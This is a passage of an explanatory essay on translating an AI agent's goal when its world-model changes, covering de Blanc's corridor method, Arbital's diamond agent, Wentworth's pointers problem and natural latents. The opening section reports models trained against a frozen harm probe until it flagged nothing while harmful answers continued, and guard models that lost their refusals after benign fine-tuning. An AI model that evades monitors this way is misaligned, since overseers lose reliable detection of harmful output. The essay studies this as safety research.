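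*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is the best demonstration of the third outcome. It describes attempts to make language models less harmful by training them until a probe no longer classified their answers as harmful. In one version the probe stayed frozen, and it soon classified none of the answers as harmful, but the models still gave harmful answers. The representations of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together to the safe side of the probe's fixed boundary. The two groups were still separable: a fresh probe scored 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, about the same as before training.

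In other versions, the researchers refitted the probe after every update, and harmful answers became much rarer. Over the whole training, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, at which point they had no overlap with the original direction. Every update pushed the activations away from whatever the current probe detected, so this rotation is not an estimate of ordinary drift. The experiment more closely resembles the agent that picks an encoder for the scores it gives. In both cases, the process can get the desired output from a fixed reader by changing the representation without changing the world or the answer.

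Shifts also happen when nobody is training against the probe. Tsatsos left the probes' threshold at its default and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUC on that set of prompts barely fell for two of the distilled models and rose for the other two. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a change that raises or lowers all of them together. A check for whether components still read a retrained network correctly therefore has to include the decisions they make, such as which requests a probe flags.

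### Safety classifiers that harmless training damaged

In the studies so far, the network usually worked well and the outside reader was out of date. Retraining can also damage the perception module itself. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) examined guard models, which read requests on their way to an AI agent and are supposed to stop the harmful ones. Companies may fine-tune a guard on documents from their own field, just as they do with the agent behind it. The researchers imitated this by fine-tuning guards on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions, with three passes through the data.

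Before retraining, Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, refused 85% of harmful test prompts. Afterwards it refused none, and all its outputs were too incoherent to count as refusing or complying. The distance between its average representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. By these measures, the information was lost. But a distance of exactly zero is suspicious. The training may have broken the network outright, or there may have been a numerical fault, so this is weak evidence about what milder retraining usually does.

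In WildGuard, a second guard model, refusals fell from 35% to 5%, and the share of successful attacks on four collections of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Yet the representation still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and the separation between the two groups, relative to the spread within each, did not fall. Hossain and colleagues attribute the failure to the part of the network that reads the representation and turns it into a decision.

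The refusal figures come from only 20 prompts and rely on keyword search, which works poorly for some guards. A third model, LlamaGuard, refused 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards, even though its internal separation had worsened. The attack results for WildGuard are more convincing because they cover many more kinds of harm and use another model as the judge.

### Readers inside the network

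Unlike a probe, the network's later layers are trained along with the earlier ones, so they can adjust as the earlier layers drift. In the grammar experiment, predictions that used the remaining rules kept improving while the weights drifted. A stale probe is therefore no evidence that the network can no longer use its own representations or that its goals have changed.

How far this reassures us about an agent depends on whether the component that holds its goal is trained with the encoder. A hand-written utility function, or a reward model left over from an earlier version, is outside the training just as a probe is, so the measurements of drift apply to it directly. A reader trained with the encoder can adapt as the encoder changes, but only on tasks that the training covers. Hossain and colleagues trained WildGuard on ordinary instructions, which gave it no practice in recognizing harm,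 so nothing in the training corrected its decisions about harm when they got worse. An agent that spends a year improving its forecasts of electricity prices might likewise get worse at recognizing spoiled vaccines.

Nearly all these experiments also test readers on a fixed collection of inputs. An agent's actions determine what it perceives next, and it favors inputs that score well. The rotated encoder in the vaccine store, for example, would fail only once the agent controlled the lights. A repaired probe with a high AUC on stored prompts has not been tested against that kind of search. The frozen harm probe was tested against something similar, because every training step pushed the network toward activations the probe would accept, and its outputs became worthless within 50 steps.

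## Translating a goal from the old world-model to the new one

Retraining an encoder changes how an agent represents facts such as a room's temperature, but the room has a temperature both before and after. A new world-model may not contain such a fact. In that case, fitting a map between the old and new encodings is not enough, because someone or something must first decide which part of the new model the goal refers to.

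### An agent that counts carbon atoms

The usual example is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, uses diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the builders know chemistry but no nuclear physics. They give the agent unlimited computing power, but it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. For each of these universes, it counts the carbon atoms that meet the definition and weights the count by the universe's probability.

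The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses includes nuclei, so the simplest explanation it can form is a universe of indivisible atoms that also contains an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. In effect, it cares only about worlds where carbon atoms are fundamental, however improbable those worlds are, and does not care about diamonds in ours.

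The agent in de Blanc's quantum example adopts the new physics and is left with an undefined goal. The diamond agent cannot give up its old ontology, so its goal stays well defined but picks out the wrong worlds. In both cases, a person with common sense would accept the new physics and conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a goal so that they refer to the same things in the new ontology.

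According to Arbital, an agent would probably need to rebind its goal long before it discovered new physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent what it already knows. The vaccine agent might start with a single number for the room's temperature, then learn that it predicts the electricity bill better by tracking the heat in each shelf, the walls and the air. The new model uses the same physics, but none of its variables represents the room's temperature.

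Rebinding can also raise questions that never came up under the old goal. Once the diamond agent knows about neutrons, it can see that some carbon nuclei have two more neutrons than usual. This carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The agent can't determine by experiment whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people may dispute even when they agree on every fact about chimpanzees' brains.

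### Changes of detail and changes of concept

How hard it is to rebind a goal depends on how its old terms relate to the new ones. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one.

The easiest cases have a bridge law, a statement that links a term of the old theory to a term of the new one. In the molecular theory of heat, for example, the temperature of a gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. An agent with a goal about the gas's temperature can substitute the new definition and keep pursuing the goal.

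Sometimes one old term corresponds to many new ones. Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain, so an agent that wants to reduce pain can't replace "pain" with any single pattern. Observation sometimes shows that the new terms belong together, since blue eyes look blue whichever genes produce them. But Pärnpuu notes that an agent aware of only one combination of genes for blue eyes would not realize it had a problem. A goal about pain could fail in the same way and leave out everyone whose pain is a pattern the agent has not encountered.

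In the hardest cases, no definition connects the two theories. Pärnpuu takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that Newton's and Einstein's theories both account well for the motion of the planets but use logically unrelated concepts of mass. Pärnpuu concludes that neither logic nor further observation would let an agent translate a goal between such theories, and that the agent would have to understand the theories themselves. That may be too pessimistic for most practical goals. Even if their concepts are unrelated, two successful theories have to make similar predictions wherever people have tested both, and an agent can use those predictions to match the states of one theory with the states of the other.

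### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's 2011 method translates a goal between models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "left". The model then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the motor symbol, and emits a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next state given one current state. The sensor matrix A also has one column per state, which lists the probability of each sensor symbol in that state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

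The translation is a matrix φ with one column for each new state, and each column lists the probabilities that its new state corresponds to each of the old ones. φ converts new states into old ones because the old utility function U is defined only on old states. The new utility function is U∘φ (apply φ, then U), which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it may correspond to, weighted by those probabilities.

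To find φ, de Blanc also fits a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent translates a new state with φ, predicts the effect of an action in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the agent starts from an old state and makes the prediction in the new model. The sensor predictions should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

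De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is 0 when the two are identical, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. D(P‖Q) adds up the divergences of all the columns of two matrices, and the best maps are those that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

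(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

The total must include both directions. If it included only the two terms for predicting the old model, φ could map arbitrarily, without increasing the total, any new state that φ⁻¹ never leads to, either directly or after a move. The agent's goal would then be arbitrary in exactly the situations that the old model did not predict.

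### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end and neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 in cell 4 and 0 in the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

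De Blanc's program started with random matrices and repeatedly changed them to reduce the total. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change could improve, and he reported the best of ten runs. The table gives his φ and the resulting utilities. The last column uses a different goal, for which the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better |
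|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc considers one other answer barely plausible, that the agent should stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it thought.

The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, sends the old ends to the new ends, but it sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with a probability of only 0.715, to new cell 3 with 0.270 and to new cell 1 with 0.014. It has to spread the probability in some way, because if it sent each old cell to a single new one, it would miss at least one of the five new cells. The translated model would then rule out moves into that cell, which do happen, and the divergence would be infinite.

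Even the best fit is imperfect, since crossing five cells takes one more move than crossing four. With natural logarithms, the total divergence for de Blanc's matrices is about 6.9, nearly all of it from the transition terms. Translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original for the end cells, and an old middle cell returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. But new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as cell 2 or cell 4, so de Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the original does not hold for that cell.

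Suppose an agent with the five-cell model of the corridor wants to stand in the middle, in cell 3. It switches to the four-cell model to save memory, and later switches back. If it translates its goal each time with de Blanc's matrices, cells 2, 3 and 4 have utilities of 0.270, 0.276 and 0.283 after the switch back, so the agent now prefers cell 4. It would avoid this particular loss if it kept the original goal and translated that afresh for every new model.

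### What the averaging changes

Even when the map is good, averaging can alter a goal by introducing attitudes to risk that nobody specified. For the old agent that preferred to be further right, cell 2 was worth the same as a coin flip between cells 1 and 3. In the new model, cell 2 is worth 1 and the coin flip only 0.75, so the agent avoids the gamble. At the other end of the corridor, cell 4 is worth 2 and a coin flip between cells 3 and 5 is worth 2.25, so the agent prefers to gamble.

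The result would be worse without the probabilities. If every new state had to correspond to exactly one old state, a utility function defined on whole degrees would change only in steps when translated to a model that tracks tenths. The vaccine agent would have no reason to cool the store from 6.4 °C to 5.6 °C, because both would count as 6 °C. A φ with suitable probabilities can smooth the steps, as it does for the middle cell. But φ is fitted without using the utility function, so the smoothing may not suit the goal.

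One possible remedy is to choose the smoothest or simplest utility function on the new states that agrees on average with the old one. Somebody then has to specify in advance what counts as smooth or simple, which is a preference about preferences. Such preferences are also needed when the new model contains something wholly unfamiliar. For example, if an agent is cautious about one resource and discovers another, its old utility function doesn't specify how cautious it should be about the new one.

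The translated goal also does not reflect any distinction the old model did not make. Suppose the vaccine agent's old model recorded only the room's temperature, and its new model tracks the temperature of each vial. If φ matches states by the room's temperature alone, U∘φ gives the same score to two stores with the same room temperature, even if every vial in one is at 4 °C and the vials beside the cooler in the other have frozen.

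Another objection is that an agent rarely needs to search for φ blindly, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity's formulas for combining velocities, for example, reduce to the familiar ones at low speeds. An agent that finds the fifth cell by walking through the corridor knows where that cell is. This is a good reason to keep a record of why a model changed. The objection applies less to a network retrained from scratch, which comes with no such record.

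The search for φ worked for a corridor of five cells, but de Blanc says the method is computationally intractable for large ontologies. A store with twenty shelves, each at one of ten temperatures, has 10²⁰ possible states, so a φ between two such models would have 10⁴⁰ entries. A realistic agent would reason about shelves for some purposes and molecules for others, rather than list states. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with such layered models.

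Some failed translations are more dangerous than others. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, in which a goal so scrambled that the agent can no longer influence its own utility poses little danger. Armstrong rates the danger highest when the new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. The distortions in the corridor are mild examples of this. An agent that prefers cell 4 to cell 3 by 0.283 to 0.276 looks much like one trying to stand in the middle.

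### When the sensors and motors change too

So far the old and new models have shared their sensor and motor symbols, as the method requires. The corridor is simple enough to show what happens when they don't.

Suppose first that the agent keeps its motors but gets a new sensor, whose readings are unfamiliar symbols. It has to learn a new model by moving around and recording the readings that follow. *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) presents methods for a robot that starts with even less, knowing nothing about its sensors, its motors or its environment. The methods rely on general regularities, such as that motor signals usually change sensor readings smoothly, and they produce a layered model of the robot's world. A model learned this way can predict the next reading, but none of its states is labeled "right end".

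The sensor terms in the criterion are now useless because the two models have no readings in common, but the transition terms still work. The agent can keep moving left until its position stops changing, and the new sensor's reading there marks the left end. A map that reversed the corridor would predict that another move left takes the agent away from the wall, which never happens. The same reasoning would correct the swap in the vaccine store. The agent still has its old cooler, so the number that falls when the cooler runs must be the temperature error.

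Knowing the motors does not fully determine φ. A φ that treats new cells 4 and 5 both as old cell 4 has a total divergence of about 5.0 on the transition terms if φ⁻¹ is chosen to suit it, compared with 6.9 for de Blanc's matrices. The old sensor would have ruled out this merger, because it never showed "right end" in new cell 4. Without that sensor, the agent may adopt a goal that is fully satisfied one cell short of the end. Merging cells at the left end instead fits equally well and leaves the goal intact, so the choice between the two mergers is arbitrary.

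Now suppose the motors are new as well, with two commands, P and Q. The agent has to match the commands with "left" and "right" while it matches the cells. Suppose P moves the agent left. Besides the correct match, there is a mirror image that reverses the order of the cells and takes P for "right".

The correct map and its mirror image have the same divergence. Let J be the matrix that reverses the order of the four old cells. Moving right in a reversed corridor is the same as moving left in the original, so JT₀ᴿJ = T₀ᴸ. The mirror image replaces φ with Jφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹J, so it predicts the effect of P as φ⁻¹JT₀ᴿJφ = φ⁻¹T₀ᴸφ, which is the correct map's prediction. In the terms that run the other way, the reversal only reorders the rows and columns of both matrices, which leaves the divergence unchanged. Unfamiliar sensor readings don't distinguish the two maps either, because the agent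 can swap the symbols for the two ends as well.

The correct map gives new utilities of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), but the mirror image gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so an agent using the mirror image walks to the left end, stays there, and gives itself a perfect score. More exploration would not help, since both maps predict every possible experience equally well. Running the search more times would not help either, because it should find each map about half the time.

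| What the agent keeps | How it can tell left from right |
|---|---|
| Old sensors and old motors | From either |
| Old motors only | It moves left until it reaches a wall |
| Old sensors only | The sensor identifies the two ends |
| Neither | It cannot, unless the corridor itself is lopsided |

A very similar problem arises when researchers want one robot to imitate another that has different sensors or a different body. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that there is no sensible way to measure how far a state of one robot is from a state of the other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by comparing distances within each robot's own set of states. Computing it involves searching for a matching in which any two states of one robot are as far apart as the corresponding two states of the other.

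Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, used this distance as the only reward to train a simulated two-legged walker from a single recording of a simulated cheetah running. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move like the cheetah either forward or backward. The researchers expected this because they had proved that their method finds the right behavior only up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a reflection.

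Fickinger and colleagues note that running the method with different seeds makes it possible to find the right behavior. This works if someone knows that the aim is to move forward. An agent choosing between two translations of its own goal could not use this remedy, because the behavior each translation produces scores highest under that same translation.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In another of their experiments, the learner's maze was a mirror image of the expert's, and every behavior that matched the expert's up to an isometry also solved the maze. Mirroring the corridor would not harm an agent that wanted to stand at either end. The vaccine agent would also be unharmed if a new encoder reported cold as positive and warm as negative, since U(a, b) = −|a| does not depend on the sign of a. The ambiguity matters when a goal distinguishes between things that are interchangeable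 in the model's structure.

Real surroundings are seldom perfectly symmetric, so the agent may be able to tell left from right. Suppose the corridor slopes upward to the right, and the agent remembers that moves to the right failed 20% of the time and moves to the left 10%. If the new motors fail at the same rates, each attempted move away from the walls provides a little evidence about which command moves the agent right. On average, about 115 moves would turn even odds into odds of 100 to 1. But this works only if the corridor causes the asymmetry. If the old failures came from a worn motor that the builders have since replaced, the same inference could lead the agent to the wrong end.

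Some asymmetries also appear only under heavy load. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) describes a robot with several limbs, where swapping limbs and adjusting the motor commands to match produces an equivalent situation. This equivalence holds in simple form only until one of the motors involved reaches its maximum torque, so a robot that always moved gently might never collect the evidence it needs to tell its limbs apart.

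Shared tasks can also narrow the choice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, align the states and actions of two agents using recordings of both performing the same tasks, without knowing which moments correspond. Many alignments may fit one task, and they expect fewer to fit as tasks are added. In the corridor, the kind of task matters more than the number. Recordings of agents walking to the nearest end would fit the mirror image too, no matter how many there were. One recording of the new agent walking to the right end, for a task known to require it, would rule the mirror image out. So would a single state that someone has identified in both models. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* mentions a variant of matching that uses such known pairs when available.

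### Goals in people's own models

De Blanc's method starts with an ontology that a programmer has written by hand and understands. But the builders' intended goal is about vaccines, patients and safety as the builders think of them. The agent's old model only approximated those concepts, so it never contained the goal itself.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that this makes it hard even to define what an AI should learn when it learns people's values. People value things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the raw signals that reach their eyes and ears. These things are latent variables, which a model infers from the signals but never observes directly. People also care about the true values of these variables rather than their own estimates. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants the friend to actually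 be happy, even if they will never find out.

An AI that wanted to help would therefore have to find what each of these variables corresponds to in its own model, and some may correspond to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

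The AI can reasonably ignore the ghosts and attend to the person's other values if ghosts are a minor concern. This is much less reasonable if the person tries to be honest, work hard and keep promises because the spirits of their ancestors would otherwise suffer. On learning that the spirits don't exist, this person might drop those values, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret them as respect for the dead. They might not trust their own first reaction. If the AI chose a translation, it would in effect make that decision for them.

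Wentworth points out that an AI reasoning with the person's model will make wrong predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the quantities the person cares about may not be defined in a better model. Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the difficulty, because they can judge only what they notice and understand. Someone who ranks possible worlds by looking at pictures will miss an atrocity that the pictures don't show, and an AI that learns from the rankings may conclude that people mind atrocities only when the news reports them. Arbital adds that consulting the programmers is also a problem, because an agent in the middle of an ontological crisis may no longer know what in its new model counts as a programmer.

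A method like de Blanc's would give no clear warning that a term in the old model has no counterpart in the new one. The probabilities in each column of φ add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to some old one. If the old model divided the world into states with happy ghosts and states with unhappy ghosts, φ would still map the new states onto those two, and the agent would try to produce the states mapped to happy ghosts. A large remaining divergence might indicate a problem, but even the harmless discovery of a fifth cell leaves a divergence of 6.9, and de Blanc gives no threshold for counting a translation as a failure.

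Most of the things people care about are probably more like trees than ghosts. In Wentworth's view, even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognize trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about the others. A model that omitted this pattern would predict less well.

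## Which features of the world any new model must still contain

If every good model has to represent a particular feature of the world, an agent can replace its model and still find that feature in the new one. A goal about such a feature would be safer than most. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which features have this property.

### Mediation and redundancy

The setting has two models of the same world, such as an agent's old and new world-models. Both predict at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be the signals from two sensors or from one sensor at two different times. Each model explains the observables with its own latent variables, or latents. The two models assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but their latents may be completely different.

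A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once its value is known. For example, if a die has an unknown bias, many sixes in the first hundred rolls suggest more sixes in the second hundred. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one set of rolls from the other, so the bias mediates between them.

A latent is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle photograph cut into small patches, where any one patch is enough to tell the bicycle's color.

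They call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk carries almost no information about the motion of those in a distant chunk.

### What two sensors both detect

By Theorem 1, any latent that mediates between the observables determines every latent that is redundant over them. Roughly, any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent contains only shared information.

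Suppose the vaccine store has a thermometer and an infrared camera, and either one alone shows whether the store is cold or warm. The builders train a new world-model whose internal states are unfamiliar, and which treats the two signals as independent within each state. If one of those states covered both conditions, with the store warm 90% of the time and cold 10%, the model would predict a warm thermometer reading with a cold camera image 9% of the time in that state (0.9 × 0.1), and the reverse another 9%. Those predictions would be wrong, because the two signals never conflict.

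In a model that predicts correctly, every state is entirely warm or entirely cold, so listing the warm states is enough to translate the old feature into the new model. This works however many states the model has, even if none of its variables resembles a temperature.

Theorem 2 adds the converse. An old latent that mediates is guaranteed to be a function of every mediating latent in any new model with the same predictions if and only if the old latent is also redundant. Theorem 1 proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that a new model could use X₁ as its latent. X₁ always mediates, because once X₁ is known it can't vary with X₂. If the guarantee holds, the old latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is what redundancy means.

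Redundancy is enough to make a feature recoverable, so a goal about the bicycle's color is safe even if the patches share other things as well. Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the observables share. As a commenter on *Natural Latents* noted, a constant would qualify without mediation, because every latent determines a constant.

### What only one sensor detects

The camera also shows whether the light is on, which the thermometer cannot detect. Suppose the light is on half the time, whatever the temperature. A new model could have just two states, cold and warm, and assign a bright image a probability of one half in each. It would predict every combination of the two signals as well as the old model did, but its latent would not represent the light, so a goal about the light would have nothing there to refer to.

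The builders may be able to protect the light by choosing different observables. It usually stays on for hours, so two images taken a minute apart nearly always show it in the same state. If those two images are X₁ and X₂, the light is redundant, and a model that explains why they match has to represent it. In the general case Wentworth and Lorell describe, one part of a system persists and another soon becomes random. The persistent part should be an approximate natural latent between an early state and a late one. This choice of observables does not protect a brief flash that only the camera records.

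A feature that depends on both sensors, such as the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, can also disappear. If the two temperatures vary independently, a model needs no latent to explain how they relate.

Two sensors may also share an error. If the sun warms the casings of two thermometers equally, the quantity they have in common is the temperature of the casings. The theorem then guarantees that a new model will contain the wrong quantity, so the builders need sensors whose errors have different causes.

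### Noisy sensors and rare events

Real sensors do not determine anything exactly. The approximate version of the theorem therefore uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. For a feature F and a new latent Λ,

H(F | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(F | X₁) + H(F | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about F that remains when Λ is known. The first term on the right is the information the observables still share given Λ, which is zero if Λ mediates perfectly. The other two terms measure how far each observable is from determining F. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives such a bound in a few lines.

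Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and each batch's majority is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Unless the bias is very close to one half, both batches have the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which limits the uncertainty about the majority given the bias to 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

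A bound in bits is hard to interpret, but the argument about warm and cold states also gives a bound in frequencies. Suppose the thermometer reads "warm" 90% of the time in some state. The camera's reading is independent of the thermometer's within that state, so the two must conflict at least 10% of the time, whatever the camera shows. The same reasoning, averaged over all states, shows that if the sensors conflict 1% of the time, the new model's state is enough to identify the thermometer's reading correctly at least 99% of the time.

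Both bounds are averages, so they do little to ensure that a new model represents rare events. If the store is warm for one hour in a thousand, whether it is warm has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. A new model that ignored warmth would still satisfy a bound of 0.058 bits, and always guessing "cold" would be right 99.9% of the time, even though the agent's whole job is to prevent the warm hours. To get a useful guarantee, the builders would have to warm an empty store on purpose, often enough that a model without a warm state would predict those trials badly.

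### Models that predict better

The assumption that both models make the same predictions fits upgrades badly, since builders usually replace a model to get better predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this assumption can't simply be weakened to "nearly the same predictions".

The counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. One model assigns probability 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being a copy of the input and 2⁻⁵⁰ to the two being unrelated. The other model reverses these probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models is only about 50 bits, but the first has a natural latent that contains the whole message, while the second has one that contains nothing. Both latents meet the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

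Some commenters doubted that this is a flaw in the theory. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject, even though it contains little information. The same commenter suggested that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep separate latents for each, as people seem to do. The post suggests that the divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness for this purpose. It also proves a bound for latents built by drawing a fresh copy of each observable given all the others, but this bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

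The 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents* still left the gap open but mentioned ways around it. One uses Solomonoff inductors, the subject of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. These are idealized reasoners that consider every computable hypothesis and favor shorter ones. No computer can run one, so this doesn't help a real agent directly.

For a single goal, a weaker assumption is enough. The argument about the store used only two facts about the new model, that its states mediate between the sensors and that it predicts the sensors' verdicts on warmth will match. The old and new models can disagree about everything else. The builders can therefore check how often the new model predicts that the two old verdicts will conflict. In the million-bit channel, the second model predicts a conflict almost every time, so the test correctly gives no guarantee.

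Suppose the sun heats the thermometer's casing during a tenth of all hours, and the new model predicts that in those hours the thermometer will read "warm" while the camera shows a cold room. The guarantee for the thermometer's reading falls from near certainty to 90%, and the exceptions can all be hours when the reading is wrong. If only the cloudy hours are counted, the guarantee is as strong as before. The agent can keep the meaning its goal had when both sensors worked, but the theorem can't determine what the goal should mean when one of them fails.

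### The missing dictionary

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Every state of the new model is entirely warm or entirely cold, but nothing marks which states are which. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but a latent and a copy with "warm" and "cold" swapped also determine each other. A mirror-image translation like the one in the corridor is therefore still possible.

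Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. If the old sensors remain, the builders can run them alongside the new model and label each state with the thermometer's reading. Without those sensors, they need another way to identify the states, such as de Blanc's method of matching them by how they change under each action.

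The translation may also be hard to compute. If the new latent is the raw signal X₁, recovering the temperature requires repeating all the work of the old encoder. An encrypted copy of X₁ would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe could read the feature, let alone a fixed line of code such as U, which failed after a simple swap.

### How often natural latents exist

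*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) compares three measures of what a pair of observables has in common. The smallest is the entropy of the largest variable that each observable determines with certainty. The middle one is mutual information, the usual measure of how much one observable reveals about the other. The largest is the least information that a perfect mediator can contain. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

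For a random bit and a perfect copy, all three measures are 1 bit. If the copy is flipped 10% of the time, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. Even replacing the copy with a random bit just 1% of the time reduces the first measure to 0, while mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

Nearly every real signal is noisy, so in practice it matters how small the errors can be. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), answers this for two signals that follow a joint bell curve, a simple stand-in for the views from two cameras in the same room. If the latent explains everything the views share, each view alone misses up to half a bit of it. Leaving some of the agreement unexplained can reduce the larger of the two kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit when the views are almost identical. Better cameras do not remove this minimum error unless the views become exactly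 the same.

The post concludes that when an AI and people share any concept, each side's version will contain something the other can't recover from its own. For most goals, this seems less serious than it sounds. Two equally accurate thermometers together give an estimate about 1.4 times as precise as either alone, a gain of half a bit. For an agent trying to hold a room at 4 °C, the difference between an error of 0.10 °C and one of 0.07 °C would hardly matter.

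These results apply even when the observables only partly reveal the latent, whereas Wentworth and Lorell require each observable to almost determine it. A commenter on *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* (2025) illustrates the difference with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Both depend on the temperature, and neither reveals it exactly. But if the mirror fogs at about the temperature at which goose pimples appear, either one determines whether the temperature is above or below that point.

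That post claimed to prove that whenever an approximate latent of the first kind exists, so does a coarser one of the second kind. Readers found a fatal error in the proof. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof, in which the coarser latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and another proof showed that it can't go below about 1.95. With a factor of 96, an original error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the coarser latent's error is at most 0.96 bits, which is almost useless for a yes-or-no feature. A factor near 2 would lower that limit to about 0.02 bits.

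### Features that matter to people

A goal may also concern something that no pair of sensors determines. One commenter on *Natural Latents* considers this the main remaining difficulty, because people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. The builders of the vaccine store ultimately want vaccines that work. A vial that froze last week and then thawed may have the same appearance and temperature as a good one. The theorem protects the temperature, which matters only because it affects the vaccine. Laboratory tests of two vials from the same batch would be better observables, since both would show whether the batch still works.

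The natural abstraction hypothesis gives more reason for optimism. In Wentworth's formulation, most human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same concepts. If that is right, a rebuilt agent will usually still have something for its goal to refer to. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have identified nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word.

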